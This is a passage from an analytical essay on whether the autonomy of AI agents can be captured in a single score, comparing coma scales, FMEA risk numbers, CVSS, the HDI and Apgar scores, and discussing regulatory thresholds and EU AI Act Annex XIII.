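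Missing ratings also cause problems. Teasdale's website tells staff to write "NT" (not testable) for the verbal response of a patient with a breathing tube and to report no total, because counting the missing response as 1 would make the patient look more unwell. Menon, Silverberg and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Assessment on Days 1–14 for the Characterization of Traumatic Brain Injury*, suggest instead that staff count it as 1 but mark the total with a "U". For an AI agent, counting a missing rating as the lowest level would err in the more dangerous direction. If an evaluator cannot find out whether a closed-source agent asks for approval and enters the lowest autonomy level, the agent may look less autonomous than it is.

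In 2018 Teasdale and two colleagues proposed subtracting one point from the coma total for each pupil that doesn't react to light. Menon and colleagues advise against this. The combined score captures only about half of the extra predictive information that doctors get by recording the pupils separately. It is also ambiguous, because a score of 8 could mean a coma total of 8 with both pupils reacting or a total of 10 with neither reacting.

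The three severity labels have caused more trouble than the arithmetic. *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* concludes that the scale is consistent enough to separate injuries into only three broad categories. Patients told Menon and colleagues that a "mild" label could lead people to dismiss an injury that still disabled them months later, and that a "severe" label could make doctors give up too early. Menon and colleagues cite a matched analysis which suggests that a third of patients whose doctors stop treatment might otherwise have recovered their independence. The total score may support only three categories, but that may be too few for decisions about treatment.

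Manley, Dams-O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *A new characterisation of acute traumatic brain injury*, therefore propose a profile with four "pillars". The clinical pillar keeps the full coma scale and adds the pupils' response. The others cover blood tests, brain imaging, and "modifiers" such as age, earlier illness and the cause of the injury. UCSF (2025) announced that trauma centres across the United States would begin testing the framework. The old labels remain common in emergency medicine, according to *A Multidimensional Approach to Acute Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026).

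*The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury* (Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the framework on 4,509 patients in a European study and 2,552 in an American one. The clinical pillar alone explained 32% of the variation in deaths within six months in the European study and 31% in the American one, and all four pillars together explained 55% and 57%. Blood tests added most to predicting whether a scan would find an injury. Imaging added most to predicting major surgery, raising the explained variation from 24% to 55% in the European study and from 36% to 80% in the American one. A single weighting of the pillars would therefore not have worked well for both predictions.

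Pisică and colleagues still used the total coma score within the clinical pillar, because it correlated at 0.80 to 0.96 with its three components. Their results come from studies in which researchers collected the data, not from busy emergency departments. Teasdale and his colleague Paul Brennan objected that the framework is much more complex than the coma scale, and that ease of use and reproducibility should count alongside mathematical performance. This objection applies to AI agents too, since raters already disagree about profiles with only five dimensions.

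### Risk priority number

Doctors could compare the coma total with deaths. Engineers who assess a new design have to set their priorities before anything has failed. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways in which a part could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often the cause occurs (O) and how likely the checks are to miss it (D, for detection, where 10 is worst). For decades, car makers and their suppliers multiplied the three ratings:

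risk priority number = S × O × D

The risk priority number (RPN) used in engineering is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10. The 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 distinct values between 1 and 1,000. No product can be 11, for example, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. An RPN of 120 can come from 24 different combinations, including (10, 4, 3), (3, 4, 10) and (5, 8, 3). John Bowles (2003) criticised these gaps and duplicates in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*. He also criticised the multiplication of ordinal ratings, which has the same defect as adding autonomy levels.

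The effect of raising one rating by a point also depends on the other two ratings. Raising detection from 3 to 4 adds 100 to the number when severity and occurrence are both 10, but adds 1 when both are 1. That may be reasonable, since a missed fault matters more when it is severe and frequent, but it results from multiplying the ratings rather than from a decision by the engineers.

Some customers required suppliers to act on every failure whose risk priority number exceeded a threshold such as 100. The 2008 manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, advised against this. In its example, failure A has ratings of (9, 2, 5) and a risk priority number of 90, while failure B has ratings of (7, 4, 4) and a number of 112. A threshold of 100 would require the supplier to act on B but not on A, although A is more severe. A threshold also gives teams a reason to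 lower a rating instead of improving the part.

In 2019 AIAG and the German car industry association, VDA, replaced the number in their joint *FMEA Handbook* with a table of "action priority". The team looks up its three ratings in the table and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. A high priority means the team must either find an action to improve prevention or detection, or justify in writing why the current controls are adequate. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

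| Failure (S, O, D) | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of braking (10, 4, 2) | 80 | High |
| Loud rattle (4, 4, 5) | 80 | Low |
| Failure A (9, 2, 5) | 90 | Medium |
| Failure B (7, 4, 4) | 112 | Medium |

The table gives the brakes and the rattle different priorities, although their products are equal. It does not put A above B, but a supplier can no longer ignore A while it works on B. Renumbering the levels would not change the priorities. Building the table required choosing a priority for every combination of ratings, though grouping the levels into bands reduced the work. A failure with an occurrence rating of 1 always gets a low priority, even if it would be catastrophic and no check would catch it. This looks risky because it relies entirely on the team being right that the failure will not happen. A similar rule for AI agents would give a low priority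 to an agent with unlimited permissions because its developer was sure it would never misuse them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's Degree of Autonomy score multiplies a bank's ratings for impact and autonomy, so it is similar in form to the risk priority number. Ten levels of impact and five of autonomy give only 50 combinations, so the bank could use a table to assign a tier to each one directly, then discuss the tools separately. Car makers' experience supports this change as a way to make priorities explicit, but the case for such a table is based on engineers' judgement about the cells, not on a count of failures prevented.

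### Common Vulnerability Scoring System

A table is harder to fill in when there are more dimensions. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws in software from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst picks a label on each of eight metrics, which cover how an attacker reaches the flaw and what a successful attack does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The system turns the labels into numbers. An attack across a network counts 0.85, for example, and one that needs physical access counts 0.2. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is

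score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user interaction,

where impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability). The system rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a machine across the network, without any help from its user, scores 9.8. If the attacker needs physical access, the same flaw scores 6.8. The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations, which share at most 101 scores.

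In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the formula's designers had not explained where the coefficients came from, and that the formula multiplies numbers attached to ordered labels as if they were measurements. They also pointed out that organisations use the score to measure risk, although it was designed to measure technical severity. A severe flaw poses little risk to a company if no attacker uses it and the company barely runs the affected program. Spring and colleagues also cite a study in which more than half of the analysts did not reliably come within four points of the correct score, a margin wider than the whole "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9.

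Version 4.0, which FIRST published in November 2023, starts from expert judgement about whole cases instead of coefficients:

1. The designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of labels into 270 groups of similar severity.
2. Experts compared example vulnerabilities from different groups, and the designers calculated an order of the groups from these comparisons.
3. Experts decided where in this order the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should lie.
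4. The designers spread the groups over the scores available within each band, and added small adjustments so that vulnerabilities within a group can also differ.

This explains where the order comes from, but it doesn't make the scores an interval scale, because the distance between two groups depends partly on how many other groups the designers had to fit into the same band. The experts also had to rank groups that they might have preferred to call incomparable.

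Version 4.0 also changed how analysts label a score. "CVSS-B" covers only the basic properties of the flaw, "CVSS-BT" adds current information about threats, "CVSS-BE" adds the user's own environment, and "CVSS-BTE" adds both. An autonomy score could carry a similar label to show whether it describes an agent as its developer shipped it or as a particular customer set it up.

The new version still measures severity, so security teams pair it with other tools. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two on 139,473 vulnerabilities, of which attackers tried to exploit 3,852 during October 2023.

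| Rule for which flaws to fix | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4%) | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65%) | 63% |

The severity rule catches more of the exploited flaws, but a team that follows it has to fix more than 20 times as many flaws overall. The comparison somewhat favours EPSS, because FIRST built it to predict exploitation, which CVSS was never meant to do.

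The Software Engineering Institute went further and replaced the number with a decision tree. In its Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a team answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed the system is and what harm to people would follow. The answers lead to an action, from deferring the fix to making it immediately. Organisations can use different trees, so a hospital and a games company don't have to agree on one ranking.

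Either approach could work for agents. Suppose a panel reduced Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions to three bands each, giving 81 groups of profiles and 3,240 pairs of groups. Dominance determines the order of 1,215 pairs. The experts would have to judge the other 2,025 or, as in CVSS, a sample of them. This is feasible, but they would need a more specific question than "which is more autonomous?". The CVSS experts were ranking severity, but many of the system's users wanted to know about risk.

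### Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) shows how a sensible change to a formula can have effects that few users notice. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. UNDP rescales each measure between a fixed minimum and maximum, first taking the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean so that a high score on one measure would make up less for a low score on another.

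The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) calculated in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* what the new formula implies about the value of an extra year of life, meaning the extra income per person that would raise a country's index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. In the 2010 report, life expectancy had a floor of 20 years and a ceiling of 83.2, and income had a floor of $163 and a ceiling of $108,211. With Y for income per person and L for life expectancy, the value of a year is

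Y × ln(Y ÷ 163) ÷ (L − 20).

With an arithmetic mean and the same floors and ceilings, it would be about 10% of income in every country.

| Country (2010) | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, geometric mean | Value of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47.0 | $0.50 | $18 |
| United States | $47,094 | 79.6 | $4,480 | $4,840 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,780 | $8,170 |

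Ravallion's own figure for Zimbabwe is $0.51, and the small difference comes from rounding. The change of formula cut the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe by a factor of about 36 but hardly changed it in rich countries. Economic growth of 0.3% would have offset a one-year fall in Zimbabwe's life expectancy, leaving its index unchanged. Ravallion also found that the index's implicit value for extra schooling was many times the economic return. He argued that a different formula could have avoided much of this while still limiting how far one dimension could compensate for another.

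This happened because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the index's floor of $163, which made its income score only about 0.01. The index takes the geometric mean of three scores, so a gain counts by the proportion it adds to a score. An extra 50 cents of income therefore raised the index about as much as an extra year of life. UNDP later lowered the floor to $100. With Zimbabwe's 2010 figures, that change alone would have raised the implied value of a year of life from $0.50 to $3.69, even though the floor has no bearing on what a year of life there is worth.

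Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi (2011), who had worked on the new index at UNDP, defended it in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques*. They argued that the index measures people's capabilities and is not a welfare function for governments to maximise, so nobody should read its trade-offs as prices for human lives. In their view, income is in the index for the other things people can do with it, and a few dollars make more difference to those in a very poor country. The index therefore gives a year of life in Zimbabwe a low dollar value more because a dollar matters so much there than because a year matters little.

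The second argument has merit, but it does not explain why changing the method of averaging should make a dollar matter 36 times as much relative to a year of life. The first argument depends on how people use the index. Governments do watch their rank, and a government that wanted to raise it would use the trade-offs to find the easiest way. A developer that wanted its agent to fall below a regulatory threshold would do the same.

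Chojecki's AAI-Index, which also takes a weighted geometric mean and measures each axis from a floor, could produce similar trade-offs. Suppose memory and autonomy have equal weights, and an agent scores 0.01 on memory and 0.8 on autonomy. Raising memory to 0.02 would make up for cutting autonomy to 0.4. Publishing the trade-off rates for agents near the floor, as Ravallion did for countries, would reveal such cases before anyone relied on the index.

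UNDP has always published the components beside the HDI, so a reader can see why a country ranks where it does. In 2010 it added an inequality-adjusted HDI and a poverty index that uses Alkire and Foster's method of counting shortfalls.

### Apgar score

The Apgar score succeeded despite having flaws like those that discredited the risk priority number. The American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published it in 1953 as a quick way to assess newborn babies. Staff rate heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour as 0, 1 or 2, then add up the ratings. For heart rate, 0 means none, 1 means below 100 beats a minute and 2 means 100 or more. Apgar considered heart rate the most important sign and colour the least satisfactory, but she gave all five equal weight. The ratings can combine in 243 ways but produce only 11 possible totals.

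Half a century later, *The Continuing Value of the Apgar Score for the Assessment of Newborn Infants* (Casey, McIntire and Leveno, 2001) tested whether the score still predicted death in the first 28 days. The study covered 151,891 babies without malformations, born at a Dallas hospital between 1988 and 1998.

| Score at five minutes | Deaths per 1,000, born at term | Deaths per 1,000, born early |
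|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 244 | 315 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.2 | 5 |

Babies born at term with an Apgar score of 0 to 3 were eight times as likely to die as those with severely acidic blood in the umbilical cord, a laboratory sign of oxygen shortage. The score, which a nurse can add up in seconds, was a better predictor of death than the blood test.

The main reason is probably that the five signs are effects of the same thing. A baby short of oxygen tends to lose colour, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and finally heart rate, so the ratings fall together and the total captures most of what they have in common. The score is a common-cause measure in Bollen and Lennox's sense, unlike a total of an agent's permissions. A higher rating on any of the signs also indicates a healthier baby, which meets a condition of Dawes's defence of equal weights.

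The total is most informative near the ends of the scale. A baby who scores 3 or less must have a 0, the worst mark, on at least two signs, and one who scores 7 or more can have a 0 on at most one. Totals from 4 to 6 are much less informative because they cover 141 of the 243 possible profiles. The contrast Casey and colleagues reported is between the two ends, so it doesn't show that a baby with a 6 is better off than one with a 5.

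The same total can also mean different things in different babies. Among babies who scored 7 to 10, the death rate was 25 times as high for those born early as for those born at term. Babies born early face risks that the five signs don't cover, and immaturity itself can lower their muscle tone and reflexes. Doctors therefore consider the length of the pregnancy when they interpret the score. Similarly, an evaluator would need to know where an agent runs to interpret its autonomy score.

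The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warn against using the Apgar score to predict what will happen to an individual child. Even among term babies who scored 0 to 3, about three-quarters survived the first month. The two organizations also say staff should start any needed resuscitation before the first score is due at one minute. They recommend an expanded form that records what help the baby was getting at the time of each score, so that a baby on a ventilator and one breathing alone do not both get a 2 for breathing with no note of the difference. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a record of how often someone stepped in while the evaluator was rating it.

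## When is a single autonomy number defensible?

The risk priority number lasted for decades because engineers had to decide which faults to fix first, and multiplying three ratings gave them an order. Regulators and companies face similar decisions about AI agents. The strongest argument for a single autonomy number starts from this need to decide:

1. Regulators and companies must decide what to do about each agent, such as whether to approve it and how closely to monitor it.
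2. Consistent decisions put agents in an order. A regulator who imposes strict rules on Claude and light ones on ChatGPT-3.5 has ranked Claude as needing more control.
3. Anybody can write an order as numbers, by giving higher-ranked agents higher numbers.
4. Decision-makers therefore already act as if they had an index, and they should publish it so that other people can check its trade-offs.

The argument is right that decisions are unavoidable and that hidden trade-offs are bad. It doesn't follow that anybody needs an index of autonomy.

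### A decision may need only tiers

A regulator with two sets of rules, strict and light, has to sort agents into two groups but doesn't have to rank them within each group. There are 16 ways to sort Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems into these groups, and eight of them respect dominance, meaning that no system gets light rules while one that it dominates gets strict rules. The regulator can choose among these eight without weighting the dimensions. One of the eight puts Claude and Waymo under strict rules and leaves open which of the two is more autonomous.

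A tier is also a number, but it has only two or three values, and the regulator doesn't have to calculate it from a total. Limited inspection capacity is a better argument for the index. An inspectorate that can examine only one agent this month has to choose between Claude and Waymo, even if their autonomy is incomparable. Even then, it only has to choose between agents competing for the last inspection slot. With time for two inspections, it could examine both without ranking them.

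### Different decisions need different orders

Suppose a regulator decides that any system with a generality of 3 or more needs rules that cover several sectors. Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 qualify. The regulator also decides that any system with an efficacy of 4 or more needs physical safety tests, and only Waymo qualifies. Both decisions are consistent, but no single ranking can produce them, even with a different cut-off for each, because the sector rules would need Claude above Waymo and the safety tests would need Waymo above Claude.

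Consistent decisions therefore imply a separate ranking of agents for each purpose. Each ranking also depends on factors other than autonomy, such as the cost of a test and how much harm it could prevent. A regulator who publishes a number based on such a ranking should name it after the decision, for example "priority for physical safety tests".

### Writing an order as numbers proves little

We can turn each of the four profiles into one number, without choosing weights or losing information, by using its ratings as digits. In the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality, Waymo becomes 4442, Claude 3343, AlphaGo 3121 and ChatGPT-3.5 2233. Sorting these numbers gives the lexicographic ranking with autonomy first. If we move generality to the front and keep the rest in order, Claude becomes 3334, ChatGPT-3.5 3223, Waymo 2444 and AlphaGo 1312, so Waymo drops from first place to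 third.

We can therefore represent any ranking of agents with numbers, but the numbers contain no information beyond the ranking. Waymo's lead of 1,099 over Claude is meaningless, and the average of the four numbers would be too. Anyone who defends a single autonomy number still has to justify the ranking.

### Are stated trade-offs better than unstated ones?

The best defense of the index is that people who reject it will still make trade-offs between dimensions, but without stating them. An official who compares profiles by intuition may treat two similar agents differently, and nobody can check why. Martin Ravallion needed the Human Development Index's public formula to show that it put a very low value on a year of life in Zimbabwe.

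The reply is right about secrecy, but a table can state a trade-off too. The table of action priorities that replaced the risk priority number is just as public, and engineers can read directly from it how to treat a fault. With a formula, someone has to work out the exchange rates first. Users of the Human Development Index had its new formula before Ravallion worked out its rates.

Thresholds for separate dimensions are also public, but a defender of the single number can fairly object that they make crude trade-offs too. Suppose an agent gets strict rules if it reaches level 3 on at least three of the four dimensions. An agent at (3, 3, 3, 0) gets strict rules, while one at (5, 5, 2, 2) gets light ones. The regulator can fix this by adding a rule for agents with very high autonomy and efficacy, but each added rule makes the rulebook longer and gives lobbyists another clause to argue about.

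Practical considerations also justify publishing a careful total alongside the profiles, but not in place of them. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) cites the OECD's view that people will go on building composite indicators despite their many deficiencies, because a general audience finds them easy to understand. If regulators publish only profiles, a journalist or a developer's marketing department will add them up. An official index with published reasons would probably be better than theirs.

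### Four conditions that can justify a number

A single autonomy number is defensible for ranking agents if, in every pair, one agent dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Any positive weights then produce the same ranking and affect only the sizes of the gaps. The dominance condition is easy to check, but adding an agent can break it.

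A single number can also be defensible if the ratings have one common cause. Researchers have better evidence of this for capability than for autonomy. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension reproduces models' results on 39 benchmarks well. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show what this means for deciding when a model counts as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. Working as external researchers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, they scored 15 language models on four domains, such as search and logical reasoning. Each score is the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time.

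Burden and colleagues then took the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of each model's scores. Each model's abilities were fairly balanced, so the three means rarely differed by more than 0.1. On the published averages, the same models pass whichever mean we use, at every threshold from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. A common cause settles how to combine the scores but not where to put the threshold, which matters much more. Eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 captures the models that people intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's averages are 3.84 to 3.90, so it just fails at 4.0, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes.

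Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, rely on the same condition when they use principal component analysis to weight benchmarks. They base the cut-off on the score of a reference model, such as GPT-4o, and would update the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. They cite earlier work in which three components explained 97% of the variation in capabilities, but warn that such results may be unstable because the set of models and benchmarks keeps changing. The nearest evidence for autonomy is Presgraves's ratings of six systems, all made by one person.

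Saisana and Tarantola (2002) define composite indicators as combinations of measures that have no common meaningful unit and no obvious weights, but a stated purpose can supply both. Suppose a company wants to know how much staff time its agents need. Reviewing the log of an unattended hour takes 5 minutes, and checking a task that the agent started itself takes 10. Each week, Agent A works unattended for 30 hours and starts 4 tasks, so it needs 190 minutes of staff time. Agent B works unattended for 10 hours and starts 8 tasks, so it needs 130.

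These numbers are on a ratio scale, so the company can add them across its agents to plan staffing. They measure workload, though, not autonomy. At another company, where reviewing an hour takes 1 minute and checking a task takes 20, A would need 110 minutes and B 170. The number is defensible within one company because its weights are that company's own reviewing and checking times.

Finally, a single score can be defensible if it predicts an outcome, as the Apgar score did. Its builder should fit it on some agents and test it on others, then keep testing it, because developers will change their agents once the score has consequences. Rare outcomes need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that agents below a cut-off cause incidents on fewer than one task in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 tasks without an incident, and these would have to be the same kinds of task the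 agents face in use.

### Tracking one agent over time

Successive versions of one agent are more likely than different products to satisfy the dominance condition. If Claude's autonomy rises from 3 to 4 and nothing else changes, the new profile dominates the old one. Every index with positive weights then goes up, so the direction of the change is reliable, but its size is not.

An update can also raise one rating and lower another. Suppose an agent rated (4, 3, 4, 3) gets more powerful tools, which raise its efficacy to 4, and new approval requests, which lower its autonomy to 3. The total stays at 14, so an alert based on the total would not go off. A company could instead set the alert to go off when any rating changes, and use the total only to chart the long-term trend.

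The chart also needs a constant method. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% without any change in the models. A company that changes its raters, weights or scale endpoints should recalculate older versions' scores or start a new series.

### Comparing products in public

A single autonomy number is hardest to defend in a public league table. The products differ in kind, readers have different purposes, and nobody has calibrated an autonomy score against an outcome that all those readers care about. A hospital choosing software and a city licensing driverless cars would weight the dimensions differently. A developer may also want a high place to look advanced or a low place to look safe, so an error in either direction would benefit somebody.

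A league table is more defensible when it compares similar agents, such as coding agents that run in the same kind of environment, because they differ on fewer dimensions. Even then, a bucket order, which ranks tiers of agents but not the agents within a tier, is safer than exact ranks, and it should appear with the agents' profiles.

### Setting an approval threshold

A cut-off on the total lets low scores on some dimensions fully offset high scores on others, which is a serious problem for a regulator deciding which agents need approval. Suppose agents with a total of 12 or more need it. Claude and Waymo both would. A controller that runs a city's water pumps unsupervised, with the profile (5, 4, 1, 1), totals 11 and would not. Among the 144 possible profiles with at least 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, 25 fall below the cut-off. The cut-off also encourages developers to make whichever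 change most easily lowers the total. A developer whose agent scores exactly 12 can avoid needing approval by narrowing its range of tasks, even if the remaining task is the dangerous one.

Separate triggers avoid this. A regulator could require approval for any agent that reaches 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, and add another trigger for very general agents. External researchers have proposed separate measurements to the Joint Research Centre, including a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* treats how widely people use a model as a separate criterion and proposes a way to measure it.

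Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which use one number but need no weights because they don't add efficacy or generality to autonomy. A certificate caps the agent's autonomy level for one fixed model, set of tools and environment, so the things that affect the other dimensions stay constant.

To get a certificate, a developer would give a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run private evaluations and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. It would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

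A single autonomy level is a better guide to what to test than to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to look closely at the planning components of agents at levels 4 and 5, and at the components that decide when to ask the user for feedback in agents at levels 2 and 3. A plain ordinal scale is enough for this, because the level only has to determine what to test. Their own example shows the problem with using the level to judge danger. A safety framework may rate a level 5 agent as less safe than a level 4 agent because the level 5 agent earns money without help and the level 4 agent fails to. But if the level 4 agent lacks only a single approval from a user, the two carry similar risks.

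The assisted evaluation tends to give capable agents higher levels. An agent designed to consult the user might succeed even when nobody answers, and so get level 5 instead of the level 3 on its certificate. The certificate also covers only a very narrow, fixed setting. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible sets of tools, and the developer would have to renew the certificate for each change. Feng and colleagues propose faster renewals after minor updates, but small changes can affect autonomy a lot. For example, removing the messaging tool that an agent uses to ask questions could make it more autonomous.

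### Autonomy as a variable in a study

Researchers studying whether autonomy affects costs, errors or accidents often want a single variable for it. But entering a total into a regression forces the estimated effect per level to be the same for every dimension. When two ratings are uncorrelated and vary equally, the estimated effect of their sum is the average of their separate effects. For example, if one more level of initiative raises costs by €60 and one more level of freedom from approval lowers them by €40, the total appears to raise costs by €10 per level, which hides both effects.

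With enough agents, researchers should enter the dimensions separately and estimate the weights from the data. They can then test whether the dimensions have equal effects, which would justify using the total. If they have few agents, a total fixed in advance is a reasonable compromise, and they should describe it as one.

The common-cause condition gives a better reason to average. Suppose four ratings each reflect the same underlying quantity plus independent errors, and half of the variance in each rating is error. Regressing an outcome on one rating then recovers about half of the true effect, while regressing it on the average of the four recovers about 80%. If the ratings are instead permissions that define autonomy, averaging doesn't have this benefit, because the differences between permissions are real differences between agents, not errors.

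### What should accompany a number

The handbook that Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote for the OECD and the Joint Research Centre covers indicators that compare and rank countries. Applying its methods to agents requires care because new agents appear every month, while the list of countries barely changes. Mazziotta's (2024) slides for Italy's statistics institute list ten steps for building an index. Three of them come between completing the formula and presenting the results, and an autonomy index needs all three: uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, a return to the underlying data, and a comparison with other indicators.

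Its builder should publish the profile first, because readers cannot recover it from the total. Next come the weights, as exchange rates and with reasons, such as "one level of generality counts as much as one level of autonomy because…". If the builder cannot finish that sentence, the weights are arbitrary and readers should know it. The builder should also show how far the ranks move under other weights and other rules. For the four systems, the result is:

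| System | Profile | Total | Rank by total | Ranks under any positive weights | Ranks under five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | (4, 4, 4, 2) | 14 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | (3, 3, 4, 3) | 13 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | (2, 2, 3, 3) | 10 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| AlphaGo | (3, 1, 2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

The five rules are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the minimum and the maximum. Agents that tie share the higher rank. The ranges show a rank in the same way whether many weightings produce it or only a few. Waymo, for example, comes third in only 2 of every 36 weightings, so a builder should also report the share of weightings that produce each rank.

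The number should also be accompanied by the agreement between raters on each dimension, reported separately as Cihon and colleagues did. Small disagreements can change the order of systems with close scores. Suppose a second panel rates the four systems again, and each new rating has a 20% chance of being one level higher and a 20% chance of being one level lower, independently of the others. Waymo's one-point lead over Claude becomes a lead for Claude about 20% of the time and a tie about 19% of the time. Claude's six-point lead over AlphaGo disappears in fewer than one in a thousand cases. A table of the scores should therefore mark the order of Claude and Waymo as unsettled.

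### The case for a set of indicators

The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi made the best-known case against relying on one number in their 2009 report to the French president on measuring economic performance and social progress. They compared a country's indicators to a car's dashboard. A dial that added the car's speed to its remaining fuel would be useless, because the driver needs both readings separately. They did not oppose all indices, and wanted statistical offices to publish the information people need to build different ones.

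A car dashboard works because each dial goes with an action, such as braking or refuelling. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions are similar, since each bears on a separate question for whoever governs the agent. But many cars also show their remaining range, which combines the fuel left with the rate at which the car burns it. This number is useful because it has a unit and a single purpose. An autonomy register could likewise show separate ratings and add a combined figure only where a particular decision requires one.

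A set of indicators has its own weaknesses. A developer can advertise only the rating that makes its agent look best, and an official with ten indicators can justify almost any decision by choosing among them. Rules that connect the indicators to decisions limit this freedom, but someone has to write them before the cases arise.

### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on a set of criteria that includes autonomy, so it shows how legislators have handled the choice. It concerns general-purpose AI models, which can serve as the basis for many agents, and it places extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk". Annex XIII, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), lists seven criteria that the European Commission must take into account when it designates such a model itself:

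- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to
- its impact on the internal market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights, no formula and no scale for autonomy. Its only number is a threshold for market impact, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. Under *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on "an overall assessment of the criteria", which leaves the trade-offs to the European Commission's judgement.

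The lack of stated weights does not mean that the criteria count equally. Three of the seven criteria describe the size of the model and its training, so equal weights would give size 43% of the total. Autonomy is one of five considerations within the criterion on capabilities, so if these also counted equally, it would get 1/35 of the total, or about 3%. Yet the European Commission states in its guidance on AI agents that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A fixed weight in a sum cannot represent a criterion that sometimes decides a case alone and sometimes hardly counts.

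The Act does use a single number elsewhere. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. This number is a count on a ratio scale, not a composite. It works as a simple first screen, because the Commission can still use its judgement to designate a model below the threshold after considering the full list in Annex XIII.

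This arrangement leaves a developer with little idea of how much its model's autonomy would count. A "level of autonomy" is also hard to assign to a model, because the same model can run inside an agent that asks about every step and one that never asks. The annex doesn't specify whether the European Commission should rate the most autonomous agent that somebody could build on the model or the agents that people actually use. The Commission announced that its AI Office would clarify how it classifies models with systemic risk. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, an internal document shows that the Commission has given lower priority this year to rules on the criteria for designation.
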